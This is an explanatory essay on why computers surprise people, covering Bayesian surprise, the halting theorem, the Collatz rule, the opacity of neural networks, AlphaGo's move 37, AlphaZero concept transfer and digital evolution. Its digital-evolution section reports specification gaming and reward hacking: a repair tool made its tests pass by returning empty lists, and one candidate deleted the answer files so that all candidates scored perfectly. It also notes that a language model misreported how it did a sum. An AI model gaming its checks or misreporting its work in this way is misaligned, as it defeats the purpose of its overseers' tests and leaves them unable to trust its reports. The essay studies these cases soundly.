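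This ranking depends on more than the drop in error. Very noisy images start with so much error that they can lose a lot of it without showing any structure, so Ren added one term that favours a moderate starting error and another that favours a low final error. The scores therefore depend partly on how much unfamiliarity Ren decided was right. They also come from a small network tested on small grey images, and a separate study would have to show that people value what the network learns quickly.

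### Can a model confound anyone?

Philosophers of science have also discussed surprise from computer models, usually without mathematics. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued in 2005 that a model can surprise scientists but only an experiment can *confound* them. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) quotes her definition of a confounding result as "both surprising and unexplainable within the given realm of theory".

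Her reason is that the scientists who build a model set the limits on its behaviour and can trace even an odd outcome back to what they put in. In an experiment, the material can behave in ways that no theory covers, provided the experimenters leave it enough freedom. The philosopher Claus Beisbart illustrates this with the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887, which undermined the belief that the Earth moves through an invisible ether. A simulation would have needed an assumption about the Earth's speed through the ether, so it could not have overturned that assumption.

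Wittgenstein wrote of a mathematical proof, "If you are surprised, then you have not understood it yet." He thought surprise was a proper response to an experiment, but that surprise at the end of a chain of inference only shows confusion.

Morgan is right that a simulation cannot supply a fact about the world that is neither in its assumptions nor implied by them. This does not mean that only experiments produce valuable surprises, a generalisation Parke (2014) rejects in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*. She discusses a long-running study by Richard Lenski's group, in which twelve identical populations of bacteria evolved in flasks. In three of them the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold within 10,000 generations, although one might have expected it to stay level or fall. The study is an experiment on bacteria, but Parke argues that it could also count as a simulation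 of evolution outside the laboratory.

Adrian Currie offers a better test in *The Argument from Surprise* (2018). He argues that an investigation can be *productively* surprising if its results can conflict with what researchers have reason to expect, and if those expectations concern a wide range of subjects. Experiments meet these conditions by testing ideas against new observations, and simulations can meet them by combining different parts of what people already know. In one of Currie's examples, a simulation of how sauropod dinosaurs walked gave an unexpected result that made the investigators reconsider their explanation of the gait.

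The coin example does not meet Currie's second condition. Ten heads produce 5.6 bits of Bayesian surprise, but the observer learns only about one coin. A result with a lower score might matter far more if it upset expectations across a whole field.

French and Murphy extend the idea of productive surprise to thought experiments and derivations. Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one. On Aristotle's theory, the pair should fall faster than the heavy ball alone, because it weighs more, and also slower, because the light ball holds the heavy one back. The argument gave people a reason to abandon the theory without a physical experiment.

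French and Murphy's other main case is Einstein's 1905 derivation of *E* = *mc*². If Wittgenstein were right that people are surprised by proofs only because they lose track of the steps, a short proof should surprise hardly anyone. Einstein's paper was three pages long, but the physicist Lise Meitner, who heard him present the result in 1909, found it so new and surprising that she still remembered the lecture clearly more than fifty years later. Physicists already knew of some relation between mass and energy in electromagnetism. French and Murphy suggest that the surprise lay in deriving one from general principles about space and time.

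Whether this result was confounding depends on the starting theory. Special relativity explains it, since Einstein derived it from that theory, but the older electromagnetic picture of the world did not. This is a problem for Morgan's definition, because some theory can explain nearly any result, including the theory people adopt afterwards.

French and Murphy also propose that surprise can be a sign of fertility, meaning that a theory will probably lead to further discoveries. In 1939 Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's formula to explain nuclear fission. This is an impressive example, but it is a success, and showing that surprise is a good guide would also require counting the surprising derivations that led nowhere.

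### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas measures value in the ordinary sense. Ten heads in a row have the same Bayesian surprise no matter how much depends on the result. Compression progress comes closer because people often enjoy finding patterns, though they can also be absorbed by patterns that have no value.

The formulas also do not measure understanding. The observer who now believes in the two-headed coin may have no idea who made it or why. Meitner said that in 1909 she had not yet grasped the full implications of relativity, so her surprise came well before her understanding. French and Murphy mention a suggestion that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structures of proteins, surprised people without disrupting any theory. They set the case aside because the program does not explain the structures it predicts. Such a prediction may have a very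 high surprisal for a biologist without changing the biologist's theories.

Bayesian surprise also requires an observer to consider more than one explanation possible. Someone who gives the two-headed coin zero probability will attribute ten heads to luck. The ten heads still have a surprisal of 10 bits, but their Bayesian surprise is zero because Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability from zero.

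The physicist Henri Becquerel had been studying phosphorescence, and Wilhelm Röntgen had recently discovered X-rays. So when Becquerel found that his photographic plates had fogged, he was prepared to think that the fogging meant something, rather than dismiss it as bad luck. It led him to discover radioactivity. No prior probability for radioactivity could have captured this readiness, because nobody had yet thought of radioactivity.

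## Why a rule-following machine can be unpredictable or opaque

Programmers often fail to foresee what their machines will do, and sometimes cannot explain it afterwards, even though they usually have everything they would need to work it out. Becquerel, by contrast, could not have worked out radioactivity from anything he already knew.

Being unable to predict the result of a process is different from not knowing how the process produced it. A parent may expect a child to refuse spinach without knowing how the refusal comes about. Someone can also understand every step of a calculation without being able to predict its result.

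### The halting theorem

Some programs finish, and others run forever, for instance because they keep repeating the same steps. According to the halting theorem, no procedure can determine in advance, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. The theorem goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936, though later logicians put it in this form.

To prove it, suppose such a procedure exists as a program, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H prints either "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it runs H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then goes into an endless loop if H prints "stops", and stops if H prints "runs for ever".

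Now suppose someone gives D its own text. If H prints that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H prints that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a program that is always right. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes, such as whether it gives the answer 7 for some input.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it stops, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. If a program does stop, anyone can predict its output by running a copy first.

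The theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If it has taken more steps than that without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state, and without fresh input or a random element it will repeat the same cycle forever. Running the machine for that many steps would therefore show whether it ever stops. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits and nobody could wait that long, so the usual obstacle to prediction on real computers is time.

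### The Collatz rule

A rule from arithmetic shows how much work a prediction can take. You start with any positive whole number. If it is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you multiply it by three and add one. You repeat this with each result until you reach 1.

Starting from 26, the rule gives 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is ten steps. Starting from 27, it gives 82, 41, 124, 62 and so on. This sequence climbs to 9,232 at the 77th step and reaches 1 only at the 111th. Someone who had just worked through 26 would have no reason to expect this.

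The Collatz conjecture, named after the German mathematician Lothar Collatz, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős as saying that "mathematics may not be ready for such problems". David Barina has used computers to check every number below 2⁷¹ (about 2.4 × 10²¹), but any such check leaves infinitely many numbers untested. Angeltveit (2026) writes in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* that a proof still appears to be out of reach with current techniques.

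A simple argument supports the conjecture. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so a halving always follows. Elsenhans (2025), in *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers*, counts the two operations as one step. Each step then multiplies an odd number by roughly 3/2 and an even number by 1/2. If odd and even numbers turned up equally often, two steps would on average multiply the number by 3/2 × 1/2, or 3/4, so it would tend to shrink. But the sequence is not random, so this argument cannot exclude a starting number whose sequence contains enough odd numbers to keep it growing.

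People can settle some cases without running the rule. Anyone who checks the numbers in order can stop as soon as a sequence falls below its starting number, because they have already checked every smaller number. An even number does this in one step. A number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has the form 4*k* + 1. The rule turns it into 12*k* + 4, then 6*k* + 2, then 3*k* + 1, which is smaller than the starting number if *k* is at least 1. That leaves only the numbers with a remainder of 3, such as 27.

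Angeltveit's algorithm saves still more work, because it takes less than twice as long to check twice as many numbers. He expects that resources like Barina's would now be enough to reach 2⁷⁷. The rule therefore allows many shortcuts, but nobody has found one that settles every case.

ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems, lists a September 2026 manuscript with a partial result on how many numbers reach 1 quickly. The manuscript claims that, below any sufficiently large limit, at least a fixed fraction of the numbers *n* reach 1 within 10.46 × ln *n* steps. For both 26 and 27, that is about 34 steps; 26 reaches 1 well within that bound, but 27 does not. The proof has passed a check in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, but ProofAtlas still lists the acceptance review as open. Even if the result is accepted, the full conjecture would remain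 open.

Conway, the inventor of the Game of Life, proved in 1972 that no general method can determine, for every rule in a wider family that includes the Collatz rule and every starting number, whether the rule reaches 1. The rules in this family divide a number by some fixed number and use the remainder to choose the next step. Conway showed that they can imitate any computer program, so such a method would also solve the halting problem. His proof leaves open whether the original Collatz rule is one of the difficult cases.

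### Results one can get only by running the process

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can predict its outcome with much less calculation than the process itself takes. The motion of one planet around one star is reducible, because astronomers have formulas that give the planet's position a thousand years from now without following it day by day.

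Wolfram's favourite example of the opposite is Rule 30, which builds up a pattern of black and white squares row by row from a single black square. It makes a new square black if exactly one of the following is true:

- the square above it and to the left is black;
- at least one of the squares directly above it and above it to the right is black.

The middle column looks like the tosses of a fair coin. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an amateur project working on the problem, nobody has yet proved whether this column ever begins to repeat. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about it. One was whether finding the *n*th square always takes at least about *n* steps, which is close to asking whether the column is irreducible. So Wolfram's best-known case of irreducibility began as a conjecture, based on people having looked for shortcuts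 and found none.

Irreducible calculations exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve some problems in a given time but not in substantially less. But they constructed these problems for the proof. It is much harder to show that a rule people study for other reasons has no shortcut, and failing to find one is weaker evidence than a proof.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in 1997 to define *weak emergence*. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but simulating the system is the only way to derive it. The emergence is "weak" because nothing happens beyond what the rules produce.

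In the Game of Life, a glider is a shape of five squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, anyone can work out that after four million steps it will be a million squares away, so its position is not weakly emergent. Another shape of five squares, the R-pentomino, spreads into a large irregular mess that settles down only after 1,103 steps. People found that number by running the rules, and no one knows how to work it out from the shape alone.

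Unlike surprise, weak emergence does not depend on what an observer expects. The fate of the R-pentomino no longer surprises anyone who has looked it up, but it is still weakly emergent. But Bedau's definition shares a weakness with Wolfram's. If someone found a quick way to calculate the 1,103 steps, the pattern's fate would turn out never to have been weakly emergent.

### Hidden rules and random choices

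Turing's 1950 paper describes a different obstacle to prediction, which is that a machine's laws can be hard to work out from its behavior. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. He argued that a machine can follow definite laws that a thousand years of observation would not reveal, so we should not conclude that people follow no laws just because nobody has found them.

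At one reply every two seconds, an observer of Turing's program would collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, roughly one for every 600,000 sixteen-figure numbers. A list of past replies would rarely include the number being asked about, so the observer would have to work out the rule. Turing did not prove that this was impossible. Modern ciphers rely on functions whose outputs seem to be similarly hard to predict from past outputs. Cryptographers have not proved this of any function either, so they depend on long testing.

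The Manchester program was unpredictable only to people who did not have it. Turing could have predicted any reply by running a copy. With the Collatz rule, everyone has the whole program and lacks only the result of running it.

Random choice is a third obstacle to prediction, even for someone who has a copy of the program. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the most likely piece has a probability of 0.9 at each of fifty steps. The chance of picking it every time is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so two runs on the same prompt will very probably differ.

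In practice, a machine's random choices usually come from another calculation, which gives the same results if restarted from the same number. Turing remarked that an observer cannot normally distinguish a machine with a random element from one whose choices depend on the digits of π. Even true randomness leaves some things easy to predict. Nobody can say how a fair die will land next, but about a sixth of a large number of throws will be sixes.

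### Epistemic opacity

A patient reader can write out all 111 steps of the Collatz sequence from 27 to 1, but nobody could write out every step of a simulation of the climate or of a particle detector. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that such simulations put scientists in the new position of having to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities.

Discussions of opacity usually start from Humphreys's 2009 definitions, which San Pedro gives in full in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all these elements. A program that a student has not yet studied is opaque to the student, but may stop being opaque once the student has studied it. Humphreys thought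 that most simulations were essentially opaque to human beings, because no person or group could follow so many computations.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys does not make clear which elements are relevant. If an element is a large stage of the simulation, such as the state of the modelled climate on a given day, there are few enough for scientists to know. If it is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to avoid this problem by calling a simulation opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart replies that this definition covers only the familiar problem of making sure that a program solves its equations correctly, and leaves out understanding.

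To show what it leaves out, he imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not see why a variable ended up above 1, because she can know all the earlier values without knowing which of them were responsible. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. His main example is a British climate model that predicted sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know in outline why the model produced this figure, since they know its starting state and equations and have tested whether the program solves them. But it is extremely hard for them to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

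Susan's case is convincing, and it implies that a process can be opaque even if its rules are simple. Beisbart counts simulations of the Game of Life as opaque, although the rules are easy to learn. By the same standard the Collatz rule is opaque, because a person who has written out all 111 steps from 27 to 1 still cannot explain why 27 takes so many more steps than 26. Under Humphreys's definition, the rule is transparent to that person if the steps are the relevant elements.

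### Is opacity essential?

Some philosophers doubt that opacity is as unavoidable as Humphreys thought. Beisbart reports Newman's view that opacity is not essential to simulations and that good software construction may avoid it. A large physics simulation gives this view some support. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, describe the software that physicists at ATLAS, a detector at CERN, use to simulate particle collisions. About a million lines of code can be relevant to a full simulation, and perhaps a hundred million after a computer has translated them into instructions it can carry out.

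But the physicists wrote the code in parts that correspond to physical models they already understood. The roughly 250,000 lines specific to the ATLAS simulations come with about 70,000 lines of comments, and the physicists test the parts separately and together. Boge and Grünke conclude that the simulations are fairly transparent. Still, no one can follow every computation in a run, so this transparency answers Humphreys only if most of those computations are irrelevant to understanding the result.

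Boge and Grünke also add a stronger notion, *fundamental* opacity, for a process that no agent of any kind could fully know. They test for it with the demon that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, an intelligence vast enough to calculate the whole future. The demon could follow every step of a simulation or of a network's training, so neither is fundamentally opaque. A possible example of fundamental opacity is a particle's velocity in one interpretation of quantum theory, which holds that the velocity is exact but that no experiment could reveal it. Because the demon is only a human calculator with much greater powers, Boge and Grünke infer that people could reduce the opacity of computer methods to some extent.

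The inference is weaker than it looks, because Susan has roughly the demon's knowledge of a single run and may still not understand it. Boge and Grünke acknowledge that carrying out an algorithm does not by itself give insight, but they expect that being able to examine every step would give the demon an excellent basis for insight.

San Pedro's account removes much of the disagreement. He points out that the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and can become less opaque to the same person over time. Essential opacity is then the lowest level of opacity a person can reach, which depends on that person's abilities. So one can agree with Humphreys that nobody will ever know every relevant element of a simulation, and still think that careful programming and testing bring people much closer to knowing them all.

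### Why reading the weights is not enough

The owners of a trained network can print out every weight, whereas Turing's challenge was to work out his Manchester program from its replies alone. The network can still be opaque, because a weight has no meaning on its own. For example, a tiny network with two inputs, each either on or off, can detect whether exactly one is on. One internal unit switches on if at least one input is on, and another switches on only if both are. The output is on if the first unit is on and the second is off. No single weight represents "exactly one". Each input pushes the output up through the first unit and down through the second, so one has to see the whole arrangement to know what either connection is for.

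Anyone can understand an arrangement of this size. Boge and Grünke discuss a much larger network, from 2014 work by Baldi and colleagues, that sorts particle collisions. It had to distinguish collisions that produced hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons from others that leave the same particles behind. The network had five internal layers of 300 units each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 360,000 weights between these layers, about as many as the words in three or four novels. But there are 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, routes through the layers.

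The number of routes is only part of the difficulty. The ATLAS programmers can say what each part of their code is for because they wrote it for a purpose. Nobody chose the weights of a trained network that way, and the final weights contain no record of the training that produced them, which may have taken tens of thousands of passes through the examples. Turing's ignorant teacher was in this position. Even a record of every adjustment would show only that each change reduced the error slightly, not what the network had learned to look for.

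Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, regards this last question as a further dimension of opacity. He writes that even in small networks that people could inspect completely, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, draw a related contrast between networks and ordinary scientific models. A physicist's equation has a symbol for temperature or mass, whereas a network usually has no part that its makers assigned to a physical quantity.

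Experiments can sometimes show what information a network uses. Boge describes one by Chang and colleagues, who in 2018 studied a network that classified particle collisions. Physicists classify collisions by calculating the masses of short-lived particles that the detector does not record directly. When the researchers statistically removed information about these masses from the data, the network failed. This suggests that it had relied on the same masses as the physicists, although nobody had supplied those values.

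In 2025 the AI company Anthropic went further by publishing a method for tracing which internal features of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku led to a particular answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing can therefore help explain how a model reached an answer when the model's own account is unreliable. But Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of the computation.

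In its 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI instead trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. The researchers could then isolate the few connections that did a simple job, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and much of what they computed remained unexplained. Both methods make networks less opaque, which fits San Pedro's view that opacity comes in degrees, but neither comes close to explaining everything a large model does.

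### Predicting without understanding, and the reverse

An opaque system can still be predictable in some respects. Baldi and colleagues tested their classifiers on 500,000 simulated collisions. If a classifier got 10 per cent of them wrong, the statistical uncertainty in that figure would be less than 0.1 percentage points. Physicists could then predict how many mistakes it would make on the next 500,000 collisions of the same kind, without knowing which ones it would get wrong or why.

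The condition that the collisions be of the same kind is essential. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and was accurate on its test data. It failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 kelvin, because its training data included nothing so warm. They also report that object-recognition programs become much less accurate when the objects are turned to unusual angles. A new kind of task has no measured error rate, and nobody knows how to calculate one from a large model's weights.

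The table below gives one example of each combination. It uses Humphreys's standard of knowing the steps, because under Beisbart's standard the Collatz rule would belong in the right-hand column.

| | People can follow the relevant steps | People cannot follow the relevant steps |
|---|---|---|
| People can say something reliable in advance about the result | Short division: 8,712 ÷ 4 takes one step per digit, and the answer must be a little over 2,000 | A classifier with a well-measured error rate: people can forecast its share of mistakes on cases of the same kind |
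| People cannot say in advance what they want to know | The Collatz rule: every step is simple, but the number of steps from a new starting number is usually unknown until someone does the work | A language model on a new kind of task: people have neither a measured error rate nor an account of how it reaches its answers |

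## Surprising moves and designs found by search

People can make good use of a machine whose results they cannot foresee, as long as they can recognise a good result. In Turing's number puzzle, for example, a program can test one number after another and stop at 81, whether or not anybody expected that answer.

Many of the best-known surprises in computing came from programs that search by proposing candidates and scoring them. A generator proposes the candidates, such as moves in a game, designs for a robot or pieces of code. A checker scores each one, and the search keeps those that score well and uses them to decide what to try next. There are usually far too many candidates to test them all, so it helps if the checker gives partial credit, because the search can then build on small improvements. The score doesn't depend on whether a person would have thought of the candidate, unless someone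 builds that in.

### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game became the most famous example of a surprising move by a machine.

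AlphaGo could not try every continuation. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes how two neural networks made the search manageable. The policy network gives each possible next move a probability, and the search concentrates on the likelier ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved a copy of that network by having it play against itself, and used self-play games to train the value network.

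During a game, AlphaGo ran a large number of trials, each of which followed one line of play some way into the future. In the version DeepMind had published that January, the program chose the move to follow at each position by taking the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the trials that included the move, and *P* is the policy network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of trials from this position, *n* is how many of them included the move, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that look human and have had few trials.

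Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 1 and there have been 10,000 trials from a position. A move with a probability of 0.3 and 3,000 trials gets a bonus of about 0.01, the same as a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and no trials. So the search eventually tries even very unlikely moves. If the first trials of such a move go well, its *Q* rises and the search tries it more often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most trials.

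The policy network learned from human games, so it can also estimate how surprising a move would be to people. After the match Google reported that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human", a surprisal of about 13.3 bits. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high estimated value for AlphaGo to choose it despite such a low probability. AlphaGo estimated a move's value partly with the value network and partly by quickly simulating games to the end.

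The 1 in 10,000 figure is a model's rounded estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, though people often repeat it as if someone had counted games. It doesn't measure how good the move was. Most legal moves in a Go position are bad, and a good predictor of human play will give many of them tiny probabilities too. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won.

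### What the experts made of it

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to limit its influence. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally thought it gave the opponent too much territory along the side. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He said later that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees.

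In a tenth-anniversary article, the South Korean newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun* (2026) wrote that people first took the move for a mistake and only later saw that it had decided the game. People who hardly doubted the convention, like the observer who ruled out a two-headed coin, could find the move improbable without learning anything from it.

Analysis by KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, is better evidence that move 37 was good than AlphaGo's win, since a player can win despite a bad move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Both programs combine neural networks with tree search, so they could make the same mistake, but KataGo was trained separately.

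In Boden's terms, the move was exploratory if the space is everything the rules of Go allow, but it broke a rule of the space if that means the style of play professionals accepted in 2016. Whether AlphaGo originated the move is a separate question, and players could learn from it either way.

### What Go players learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo choose a move and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. They scored the quality of the human's move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gave 52 per cent, the human's move scored 97.

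To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game. They looked only at the first 60 moves.

The quality of Go players' moves had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top players and strong programs became available. Novel moves also began to come earlier in the game. Before the change, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points worse than familiar ones.

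Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had become unprecedented by move 21. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before the change, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as novel. This hardly changed the trend in novelty.

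These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they do not show that the programs caused the improvement, or that novelty was the reason for it. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence on whether the programs caused the improvement. In a natural experiment, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

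Novelty in this sense can coexist with growing uniformity. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017 human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo's successor much more often, so many of the players who moved away from older ways of playing did so in similar ways.

Professional Go players have not caught up with the programs. Ten years after Lee's match, Shin Jinseo, a leading Korean professional, played three games against KataGo with a handicap worth roughly one extra move at the start. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Three games are too few to measure the remaining gap, but this handicap would once have seemed far too small for a professional to win with.

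### Teaching grandmasters from inside AlphaZero

Go players had to infer the reasons for a program's moves from the moves themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, so the network might contain ideas that human players had missed.

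They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that involved as few units as possible and was stronger, or in some cases weaker, throughout the chosen line than in the worse ones. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

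To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions involving that concept. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. A second test kept only concepts that the researchers could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest.

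One surviving concept appears in a position where a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour weakens the black king by drawing the pawn forward, though it seems to waste time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

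Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
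| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

This is encouraging, but no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles for the same length of time. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, although they think players this strong look for strange moves anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. They also admit that it is unclear what exactly unites the puzzles for one concept, so a grandmaster might have learned to find such moves without being able to say what they have in common.

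### Robots that walk on their elbows

Move 37 came from a program that had studied human games, but search can also surprise people when it starts from random designs. In digital evolution, a program copies candidate designs with small random changes, scores them with a *fitness function*, and breeds the next generation from the best. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for first-hand accounts of such surprises and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

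Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They had a program search in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. For the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible, the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

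Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

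GenProg repairs other programs by evolving their code. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores.

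The failure may also lie in the simulation. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and got nearly perfect solutions suspiciously fast. These solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulation recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

The elbow-walking robot and the toppling pole both arose from random changes and were kept because they scored well, regardless of what anyone expected. People welcome the elbow-walking because it does what Cully's team wanted, moving a robot that could not use its feet normally, whereas the toppling pole only satisfies a formula that Krcah had chosen as a substitute for what he wanted. The pole is an example of *score exploitation*, also known as specification gaming or reward hacking, in which something scores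 highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

The search cannot distinguish the two, because it uses only the score. An outsider would sometimes find it hard too. In another of the experiments, researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how it would push a box around without grasping it. The program found a way to force the gripper open by striking the box, and the gripper then held the box firmly. This spoiled the experiment, but it would have been useful to someone whose robot had broken down in a factory.

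People therefore cannot remove only the unwelcome surprises by searching less adventurously, because a search that never left familiar designs would have missed the elbows as well as the pole. They can improve the checker, and this often works. GenProg produced real repairs once researchers had closed the loopholes in its tests. But each correction covers only the failures that somebody has noticed. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his program put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the program found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

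Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the score and the intention behind it is probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. Their collection can't show how common it is, because they chose the best stories from 90 submissions. The stories do show that the problem can arise without a sophisticated machine, since some of the programs were very simple and a few of the stories date from the 1990s.

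Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules define winning completely, so a program that wins by an ugly or bizarre route has still won. But before the end of a game, AlphaGo had to rely on estimates, which could be wrong. In the fourth game, Lee found a move that led to its defeat.

### Language models as generators

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. A language model trained on human code can propose changes that are much more likely to run. Google DeepMind used this idea in FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. The language model receives some of the best programs from a pool and writes a new one. A checker then runs and scores the new program, which joins the pool if it scores well.

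FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, on a grid with three positions along each direction. A line that leaves one side of the grid comes back in at the opposite side. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. Because the result was a short program and not just a list of points, mathematicians could read it for clues about why it worked.

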